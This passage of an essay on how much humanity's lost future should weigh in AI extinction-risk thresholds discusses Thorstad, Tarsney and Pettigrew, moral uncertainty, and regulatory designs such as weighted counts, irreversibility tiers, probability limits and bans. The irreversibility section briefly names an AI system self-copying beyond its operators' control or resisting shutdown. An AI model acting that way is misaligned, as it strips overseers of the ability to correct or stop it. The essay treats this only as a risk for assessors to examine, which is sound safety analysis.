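Thorstad's objection is that nobody has given a good reason to expect a short period of danger followed by great safety. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. He examines three reasons for thinking that people will nevertheless become safer:

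- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become more prudent and united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting the world would give such a country at most twenty times as many people to protect. He thinks pessimists need a far larger change.
- **Wealth.** In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. It also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, although each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety.
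- **Space settlement.** People on several planets could survive an asteroid that hit one of them. However, Ord puts natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 this century, out of a total of 1 in 6. A hostile AI system or an engineered disease could follow people to Mars.

He leaves out another argument, that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single actor able to manage the risks. The digital enforcer that MacAskill and Assadi describe might do this, but it could also lock in a bad government. Humanity's future would then be longer but not necessarily worth more.

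Thorstad's objections show that safety is far from assured, but F can be large even if safety is unlikely. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century, with a 10 percent chance that it falls to 0.1 percent after two centuries and a 90 percent chance that it never falls. The future is worth about 641 centuries in the first case and four in the second. The average is 68 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. F stays close to four centuries only if we are very confident that the risk will never fall.

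### Whether people can still affect the distant future

Even if the future is enormous, present actions may hardly affect it. Tarsney asks in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020) whether our influence on the future fades faster than its scale grows.

He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Giving it to people in extreme poverty produces the equivalent of about 3,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on research into existential risk raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. This figure is deliberately low. He assumes that everyone working on survival for a thousand years would raise the chance by one percentage point, then calculates how much of that labour $1 million could buy.

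If the research succeeds, its effect lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe could kill everyone anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and built a civilisation in its place. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events". The second also reduces the loss from extinction, provided the lives of that species count as much as ours.

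If people begin settling space around the year 3020 and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the research does more good than the cash when nullifying events occur fewer than about 1.8 times per 10,000 years. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, they must occur fewer than 4 times per 100 million years. Thorstad's 20 percent risk per century corresponds to about 22 events per 10,000 years, which is too many in either case. But Tarsney counts these events only from the year 3020, and the danger may have passed by then.

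The thresholds depend heavily on his cautious assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the Solar System eventually supported 100 times as much value as today, the research would be better even if a nullifying event occurred every 50 years and no one settled other stars.

Uncertainty about the discount rate also gives the distant future more weight. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent. The average is about 10 percent. But if humanity survives ten centuries, the lower figure becomes about 90 percent likely, and the average falls to about 2 percent. Each century of survival is evidence that the risk is low, so the appropriate discount rate falls over time even though the true risk never changes.

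Once Tarsney allows for small chances of very favourable conditions, such as a one in a million chance that each star could power an enormous number of happy digital minds, the research is worth at least 14 billion times as much as the cash. He is uneasy about this result because the research's advantage could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of around one in a billion billion. Someone who ignores such tiny probabilities might give the money to the poor, while someone who always maximises expected value would fund the research. His model shows how much the decision can depend on which approach one takes, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

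### Aversion to miserable futures

A long future could also be terrible. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines four possible futures and measures their value by total human happiness, counting each year of extraordinarily happy life as one unit.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
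| Mediocre, or happy but much shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

If we simply multiply values by probabilities, preventing extinction is clearly worthwhile, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion units of expected value.

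Pettigrew thinks we may give more weight to the worst outcomes than this. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which adjusts the probability of getting at least a given result. Suppose a cautious person squares these probabilities. An even chance of 100 units or nothing is then worth 25 to them, so they would rather have 30 for certain, a choice most people would consider reasonable.

Squaring reduces the weight of Pettigrew's long, happy future from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion. It also reduces the chance of avoiding the miserable future from 0.9999999 to 0.9999998, which doubles that future's weight to 2 in 10 million. The miserable future now has 2,000 times the weight of the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, so this person would prefer to make extinction more likely.

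The result depends on probabilities that Pettigrew chose for illustration. If the miserable future were less likely than about 1 in 100 million, the same person would favour preventing extinction, because the better chance of a mediocre future would then matter more. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten. Pettigrew takes no position on whether to accept the conclusion or treat it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions behind it.

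Pettigrew also argues that even people who enjoy taking risks should choose cautiously when others could be harmed. In his example, a mountain guide has to decide whether to lead a roped group up a dangerous slope. Three of the eight climbers would rather turn back, and he thinks the guide should turn back even though the majority would continue. Since many future people will probably be cautious too, he thinks we should give their caution extra weight.

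Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent would explain more naturally why many people think the guide should turn back, though they do not claim that such a duty exists. They add that our choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be. Imagine a woman who could have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second adventurous. Under the rule, either choice would be wrong, because the first child's caution implies that she should have waited, and the second child's love of risk implies that she should have gambled.

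Their most practical objection applies even to someone who accepts Pettigrew's caution. People who fear a miserable future can work against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If two efforts reduce the chance of misery equally, one that makes good or mediocre futures more likely is better than one that makes extinction more likely. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire, since hardly anyone would agree to it and available means such as biological weapons might leave survivors in a worse world.

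Other defenders reject Buchak's theory. Pettigrew discusses a birdwatcher who on each of two days can see 49 new species for certain or gamble on seeing 100 or none. One gamble succeeds only if the migration has begun and the other only if it has not, so taking both guarantees 100 species. A cautious person who considers each day separately chooses the certain option twice and sees only 98. Pettigrew answers that she would take both gambles if she knew about them in advance.

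Giving great art and science a value of their own would also help. They would make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse, and if they were valuable enough, even a cautious person would want humanity to survive. Pettigrew considers this somewhat ad hoc, though Parfit had already appealed to such achievements for other reasons.

### Uncertainty about which moral theory is right

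Someone unsure whether future lives count might average F across moral theories, weighting each by how plausible they find it. Suppose they give 99 percent credence to a person-affecting view, on which F is zero, and 1 percent to the total view, on which F is 10^16. The average is 10^14, which makes losing the last one percent of people about 12,000 times as bad as losing the first 99 percent. Even a one in a million credence in the total view gives an average of 10 billion, which is enough to support Parfit's ranking if recovery is certain.

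This keeps F large, but only because a theory that the person almost entirely rejects determines the result. Tarsney observes that the total view is likely to "swamp" its rivals in this way because it assigns astronomical value to the future. The same method can also count against survival. Someone who gave 1 percent credence to the total view and 2 percent to a theory on which the future is worth −10^16 would get a negative average.

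The calculation assumes that a present life is worth the same amount on every theory. Another method rescales the theories so that the difference between peace and extinction is equally large on each. On the total view, almost all of that difference then comes from the last one percent of deaths, while on the person-affecting view 99 percent of it comes from the first 99 percent of deaths. With this scale, a person needs about 50 percent credence in the total view to accept Parfit's ranking, up from less than one in a million. A third method is to act on whichever theory seems most likely, which prevents swamping but gives no weight to a view held with 49 percent confidence.

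Philosophers disagree about which method is right and whether averaging makes sense for moral theories at all. Accounting for moral uncertainty therefore doesn't settle how large F is, because the person still has to choose a way of comparing theories, which is itself a moral question.

### Where evidence would help

Evidence could change estimates of how high extinction risk is, whether it will fall, and whether people can settle other stars. Researchers could test part of Aschenbrenner's argument now by checking whether richer countries spend a growing share of their income on preventing the worst disasters. Historical evidence about how long tyrannies last and what ends them would help show whether miserable futures are as unlikely as Pettigrew assumes.

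Forecasts of the distant future will remain weak. Tarsney reports that political and economic experts sometimes do little better than chance, and that accuracy declines the further ahead they forecast. He knows of no collection of forecasts covering more than a century that could be used to measure the reliability of such long-range forecasts.

No observation could show whether a person who is never born has lost anything, what the upper limit on the value of future lives is, or how cautious we should be on other people's behalf. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about these questions.

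Discount rates combine both kinds of disagreement. One person may discount future lives by 1 percent a year because they think humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out each year, and another because they care less about people further in the future. Both would calculate the same F today. If they learned that humanity was almost certain to survive for a million years, the first would have to raise F enormously, while the second could leave it unchanged.

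## What each view implies for AI risk thresholds

Anyone who sets a risk threshold for human extinction has to decide how much stricter it should be than the threshold for a disaster that kills millions. The answer depends on what they think extinction would destroy.

### Proposals since 2024

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) appears to be the first detailed proposal for AI risk thresholds. At the time, companies relied on capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Reaching a capability threshold shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is.

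Koessler and colleagues recommend that a regulator or company first set a limit on the probability and severity of a harm, then trace how a model could cause it and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Those capabilities would then serve as the thresholds for most decisions, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how many people it might kill. Since risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the limits to inform decisions without determining them.

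They also favour common units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. If the limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons use the same unit, a company can hold both to the same standard and divide its safety budget accordingly. But they admit that setting a limit requires difficult judgements, including how much to value future generations. Choosing expected deaths as the unit is itself one of these judgements, because it gives no weight to people who are never born.

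Later work has not settled what the limits should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives guidance on setting thresholds but deliberately recommends no standard severity scale and draws no red lines. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes and that thresholds need a justification, but they did not agree on what would justify a particular one. The researchers did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was.

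Companies have not filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) reported that developers still mostly relied on capability thresholds. It also listed as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, however safe the model is in other respects.

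### Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people

A regulator could copy the limits that other industries use, but these vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million (10^-6) for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion (10^-11) for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The Swiss authorities consider anything above 10^-9 unacceptable, and the British limit is 1,000 times that.

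Neither limit was meant for extinction, and extending them that far produces very small probabilities. If the permitted number of expected deaths stays the same, the limit for 8.2 billion deaths must be 8.2 million times stricter than the limit for 1,000. The British limit becomes about 1 in 8 trillion per year, and the Swiss limit about 1 in 800 quadrillion. These limits give future generations no weight, and nobody could show that an AI system met them.

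Some regulators tighten the limit faster than deaths increase. The Dutch limit for a nuclear accident that kills 10 people is a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and it becomes 100 times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths. By this rule, the limit for extinction would be a million times stricter than the limit for 8.2 million deaths, but only about 2 percent stricter than the limit for a war that kills 99 percent of people. The rule reflects an aversion to large accidents, but Parfit's ranking would require a much stricter limit for extinction than for the war.

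AI might also justify looser limits if its benefits are larger. Koessler and colleagues think comparisons with other industries may fail for this reason, and that regulators may have to weigh costs and benefits directly. A limit for one tunnel or one type of cargo also doesn't show how much risk a society should accept from a whole technology.

### Two risks with the same expected deaths

A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 8.2 million people gives 8,200 expected deaths per year. So does a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of extinction, which kills 8.2 billion. If only deaths matter, the two risks are equally serious.

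Now suppose that the lost future, F, is worth 100 times as much as the present population, N, and that humanity is certain to recover from the smaller disaster. Extinction then destroys N + F, or 101N, so its expected loss is 828,200 lives per year. The expected loss from the smaller disaster is still 8,200, so the risk of extinction is 101 times worse.

The same comparison gives a limit for extinction. Let p be the highest acceptable probability of the smaller disaster, which kills 0.001N, and e the highest acceptable probability of extinction. The expected losses are equal when

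e × (N + F) = p × 0.001N.

If F is zero, e is p/1,000, and it falls to p/101,000 if F is 100N. The table uses a p of 1 in 1,000 per year and several values of F from earlier sections.

| Value of the lost future (F) | Extinction limit | With p at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, if only the deaths count | p/1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| N, with a discount rate of 1 percent a year | p/2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
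| 4N, with a constant extinction risk of 20 percent per century | p/5,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 100N | p/101,000 | 1 in 101 million |
| 500 trillion lives, from Sagan | about p/61 million | 1 in 61 billion |
| 10^16 lives, from Bostrom | about p/1.2 billion | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

Someone who accepts Parfit's ranking because they think F is slightly larger than N would set almost the same limit as someone who rejects the ranking. The large differences between limits come from astronomical values of F.

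The limits are yearly, and a risk of 1 in a million per year adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over a century, which is Ord's estimate for all natural existential risks combined. An AI industry that barely met the most lenient limit in the table would add roughly as much risk as those natural sources.

The table also shows that a single low casualty threshold is enough only for someone whose extinction limit is fairly lenient. If regulators wanted an extinction limit of 1 in 101 million and their only threshold was 50 deaths, they would have to apply the same limit to accidents with 51 deaths. That would be about 100 times stricter than the British limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths. A more realistic limit for small accidents would not give enough protection against extinction.

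### Published figures for tolerable extinction risk

One way to find a limit is to ask how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who chooses whether to build AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year with no existential risk. Building it might raise growth to 30 percent, but the AI could also immediately kill everyone.

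Let W₀ be total welfare without this AI, and W₁ total welfare if people build it and survive. Extinction gives zero welfare, so if building the AI carries a probability x of extinction, expected welfare is (1 − x)W₁. The planner is indifferent when this equals W₀, so the highest tolerable x is 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off, which Growiec and Prettner represent by a number θ. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, they get these results:

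| θ | Highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any chance short of certainty |
| 1 | about 45% |
| 1.5 | about 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, the welfare from consumption has a ceiling. At 1.5, ordinary growth already achieves 99.72 percent of the welfare that the AI could provide, so there is little reason to gamble. When θ is 1 or less, welfare has no ceiling, and enough wealth can compensate for an enormous risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are in that range.

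Caring more about the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk, depending on θ. If the discount rate falls from 3 percent to 0.2 percent when θ is 1, the tolerable risk rises from 45 to 88 percent, because the planner gives more weight to the immense wealth of later centuries. When θ is 1.5, the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, because the slower economy eventually provides nearly as much welfare.

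These chances apply to a single gamble, so they can't be compared with yearly limits. Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that builds up as the economy grows. With θ at 1.5 and the same discount and growth rates, the planner would accept a risk that levels off at no more than about 1 in 11,000 per year. They warn that people's ordinary choices about consumption may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity would accept. The results are much better at showing how sensitive a cost-benefit limit is to its assumptions than at identifying the right limit.

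Another figure comes from regulators' limits on individual risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, many cap each person's risk of death from an activity at 1 in a million per year. Since extinction kills everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. The individual limit therefore also caps the yearly probability of extinction at 1 in a million, without adding up deaths or counting future people. Contractualists such as Finneron-Burns could accept this reasoning because it compares individuals one at a time. The figure matches the first row of the limits table only because I set p to 1 in 1,000 there.

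Existing forecasts suggest that the risk from AI may already exceed this cap. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 per year, roughly fifty times the cap. The forecast covers all AI systems together and predates the current ones, so it cannot be used to judge whether a particular model is acceptable. But if it is roughly right, people who disagree about F can agree that the risk is too high.

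### How reliable tiny probabilities are

Physicists have already had to judge a very small chance of destroying the world. Before the RHIC collider started running at Brookhaven, some people speculated that it might create a form of matter that would destroy the planet. The official reports were reassuring, but *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that the limits they established on the risk were not small given the scale of the catastrophe.

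*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* later calculated a much firmer limit, concluding that natural events, including cosmic-ray collisions, destroy a planet like ours less than once in a billion years. Assuming that such collisions happen far more often in nature than in accelerators, it puts the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year and calls this "reassuringly small".

Whether the collider calculation is reassuring depends on F. If only present people count, a risk of 1 in a trillion gives about 0.008 expected deaths per year, or one death every 120 years. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the expected loss is 10,000 lives per year. The calculation would also fall just short of establishing the limit of 1 in 1.2 trillion in the last row of the table.

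AI risk assessors are in a much worse position because they have no billion-year record of similar events. Ziosi and colleagues point out that no relevant historical data exists even for loss of control. Assessors therefore have to rely on models and expert judgement, and the chance that these are wrong can be far larger than the risk they estimate.

Suppose an assessor calculates that the risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million per year, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation contains a serious error. If it does, the risk might be 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. Refining the calculation would barely change the total. To lower it much, the assessor would have to become more confident that the argument was sound, for example by asking independent experts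 to look for mistakes.

Companies also have an incentive to report low risk estimates, and it is hard to prove that a tiny estimate is too low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors.

### A weighted count

The simplest way to include the lost future is to add it to the deaths. If an event kills D people, humanity recovers its future with probability r, and F is the value of that future, the event's weighted severity is D + (1 − r)F. The regulator multiplies this by the event's probability and sets a limit on the result.

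People with very different views could use this formula. Parfit's supporters would choose a large F, and people who think the deaths are the whole loss would set F at zero. The formula can also cover permanent disempowerment, since an event with no deaths still scores F if people never recover any of their future. An assessor would need to estimate D, r and the probability for each type of event.

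But the regulator would have to choose F, and that choice could change the result by a factor of a million. A weighted count also permits trade-offs that many people would reject. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries that a risk can be acceptable if equal or greater risk reductions elsewhere offset it. Under this principle, a company could justify adding a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction by saving 828,200 lives a year through better medicine if F is 100N, or 8,200 lives a year if F is zero.

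### A tier for irreversible outcomes

A regulator could avoid choosing F by creating a separate tier for outcomes that humanity probably could not reverse. This approach follows most directly from the view that permanence matters rather than mortality. Extinction, an unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment would all belong in the tier, whatever their death tolls. Koessler and colleagues offer some support by recommending a larger margin of safety for harm that is more consequential and irreversible.

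A risk threshold based on irreversible loss would have to specify that the loss is irreversible for humanity, because every death is irreversible for the person who dies. Assessors would then estimate whether people could rebuild or regain control. For an AI system, they could examine whether its operators can still shut it down, whether it can copy itself to computers outside the operators' control, and whether essential services would keep running without it.

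A sharp boundary also creates problems. If the tier covers outcomes from which recovery is less likely than not, it includes a disaster with a 49 percent chance of recovery but excludes one with a 51 percent chance, although the two are almost equally bad. Unless the regulator sets a minimum size of loss, the tier also treats a permanent loss of a tenth of humanity's potential like the loss of all of it. And companies have few safeguards to apply once a model reaches such a tier. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' safeguards against loss of control were mostly descriptions of open research problems.

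### A probability limit for extinction

A limit on extinction risk alone is easier to define, because everyone can agree on what it means for no human beings to be left. Parfit's supporters and people who agree with Frick that humanity is valuable in itself have the strongest reason to want one. Someone who counts only deaths could also accept such a limit, but would set the permitted probability of extinction no lower than the level at which its expected deaths equal those allowed for other disasters.

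Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an assessor would have to show how an AI system that could devastate the world's institutions could then kill all the scattered survivors. An estimate also needs a time span, since avoiding extinction for ten years is different from avoiding it for a thousand.

A short time span could exclude much of the danger. A limit on extinction within twelve months would not apply if an AI system destroyed civilisation and the last survivors died out a century later. It also would not apply to a war that killed 99 percent of people, even if the survivors had only an even chance of recovering, or to permanent disempowerment.

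The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them combined. If twelve developers each created a separate 1 in a million yearly risk of extinction, the total would be about 1 in 83,000 a year. The American regulator of rocket launches faced a similar question on a much smaller scale. According to Koessler and colleagues, it replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which left the total about the same. A combined limit for AI would be harder to divide, because each company would want a larger share.

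Measuring only the risk a new model adds would not solve this. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company compares its model with those already available, total risk can rise steadily without any single release appearing to add much.

### A prohibition that no benefit can outweigh

The strictest design bans certain systems regardless of what they could achieve. Schuett and colleagues similarly define red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds. They note that the term has no universally accepted definition.

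Giving F a very high value does not lead to an absolute ban, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any finite loss. In Growiec and Prettner's model, even the most risk-averse planner accepts about a 1 in 87,000 chance of extinction. A better argument for a ban is that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent. Contractualists could also argue that people might reasonably reject a principle that let a company risk killing everyone for faster growth. Some supporters of the permanence view might favour a ban because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

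An assessor would probably only have to decide whether a system had a forbidden capability, which is easier than estimating a tiny probability. But the people who write the ban have to decide how likely extinction must be before it applies. Almost any action has some minute chance of contributing to extinction, so a ban on every such chance would forbid almost everything. If the ban starts at 1 in a million, it becomes a probability limit with no exceptions, and it allows risks only slightly smaller than the ones it forbids.

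A ban can also increase the total risk. An AI system might add a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction but help prevent engineered pandemics, reducing their yearly chance of causing extinction from 10 in a million to 5 in a million. Using it would reduce the total from 10 to 6 in a million, yet an absolute ban would forbid it. A defender of the ban could reply that companies would exaggerate such benefits if the law allowed exceptions, so a strict rule might be safer even if it occasionally forbids the better choice. That reply justifies the ban by its consequences, and it would no longer support the ban if regulators could reliably verify the benefits.

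### When one tier absorbs all the attention

Suppose a safety team has time either to halve an extinction risk of 2 in a billion or to eliminate a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills 8.2 million people. Eliminating the disaster risk saves 82,000 lives in expectation. If F is 10^16, halving the extinction risk is worth 10 million lives in a weighted count, so on that count the team should ignore the disaster. If F is 100N, halving the extinction risk is worth only about 828 lives, and the team should work on the disaster first because eliminating that risk is worth about 99 times as much.

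Someone who accepts the larger F might still hesitate, because the team can hardly distinguish an extinction risk of 2 in a billion from 1 in a billion. If the team prioritized that risk, it would neglect a fairly likely disaster to change a probability it cannot measure.

Separate limits can help, because meeting the limit in one tier does not excuse failure in another. Once the team has shown that the extinction risk is low enough, it can turn to the smaller disasters. But if the extinction limit is so strict that nobody can show that a system meets it, the team will always have more work to do on that tier. A regulator could instead require a fixed minimum of effort on each tier, although any division would be somewhat arbitrary.

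The conflict may be milder than it looks from these numbers. As Shulman and Thornley argue for pandemics, many of the best measures against existential risk also save people from smaller disasters. Better security against the theft of AI models could likewise help with both.

### Recoverable disasters that raise later risk

Under the worked example's assumptions, a disaster that kills 8.2 million people leaves humanity's future intact. But such a disaster might make later extinction more likely, for example by starting a war, ending cooperation between governments or leading frightened countries to give AI systems control of their weapons.

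Let q be the amount by which the disaster raises the probability of later extinction. If F is 100N, the expected loss from the disaster is approximately 0.001N + 101qN. The added extinction risk accounts for more than half of this loss once q exceeds about 1 in 101,000, so even an almost imperceptible increase in that risk could do more expected harm than the deaths.

So a regulator who cares about extinction also needs strict limits on smaller disasters. The table keeps the extinction limit at 1 in 101 million per year and shows which limit on the smaller disaster gives the same expected loss.

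| Increase in the chance of later extinction (q) | Expected loss from the disaster | Yearly limit on the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001N | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 101,000 | 0.002N | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | about 0.1N | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1N | about 1 in 1 million |

If a disaster that killed 8.2 million people also raised the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, its limit would have to be a thousand times stricter than one based on its death toll alone. The increase would still matter to someone who thinks F is zero, because later extinction would kill the people alive at the time. The limit would then be about eleven times stricter.

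Nobody has reliable estimates of q, and it could be negative, because a disaster that frightened governments into controlling dangerous AI systems might make extinction less likely. A regulator could hardly loosen a limit on that basis, since that would mean tolerating millions of deaths in the hope that people would learn from them. But the possibility that q is negative makes it harder to know how much stricter the limit should be.

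Deaths alone would again be a poor guide to q. An earthquake and an AI-directed attack on a nuclear power's early-warning system might kill the same number of people, but only the attack would be likely to bring other countries closer to war. To estimate q, an assessor would have to examine how a disaster affects the institutions, relationships and safeguards that protect survivors.
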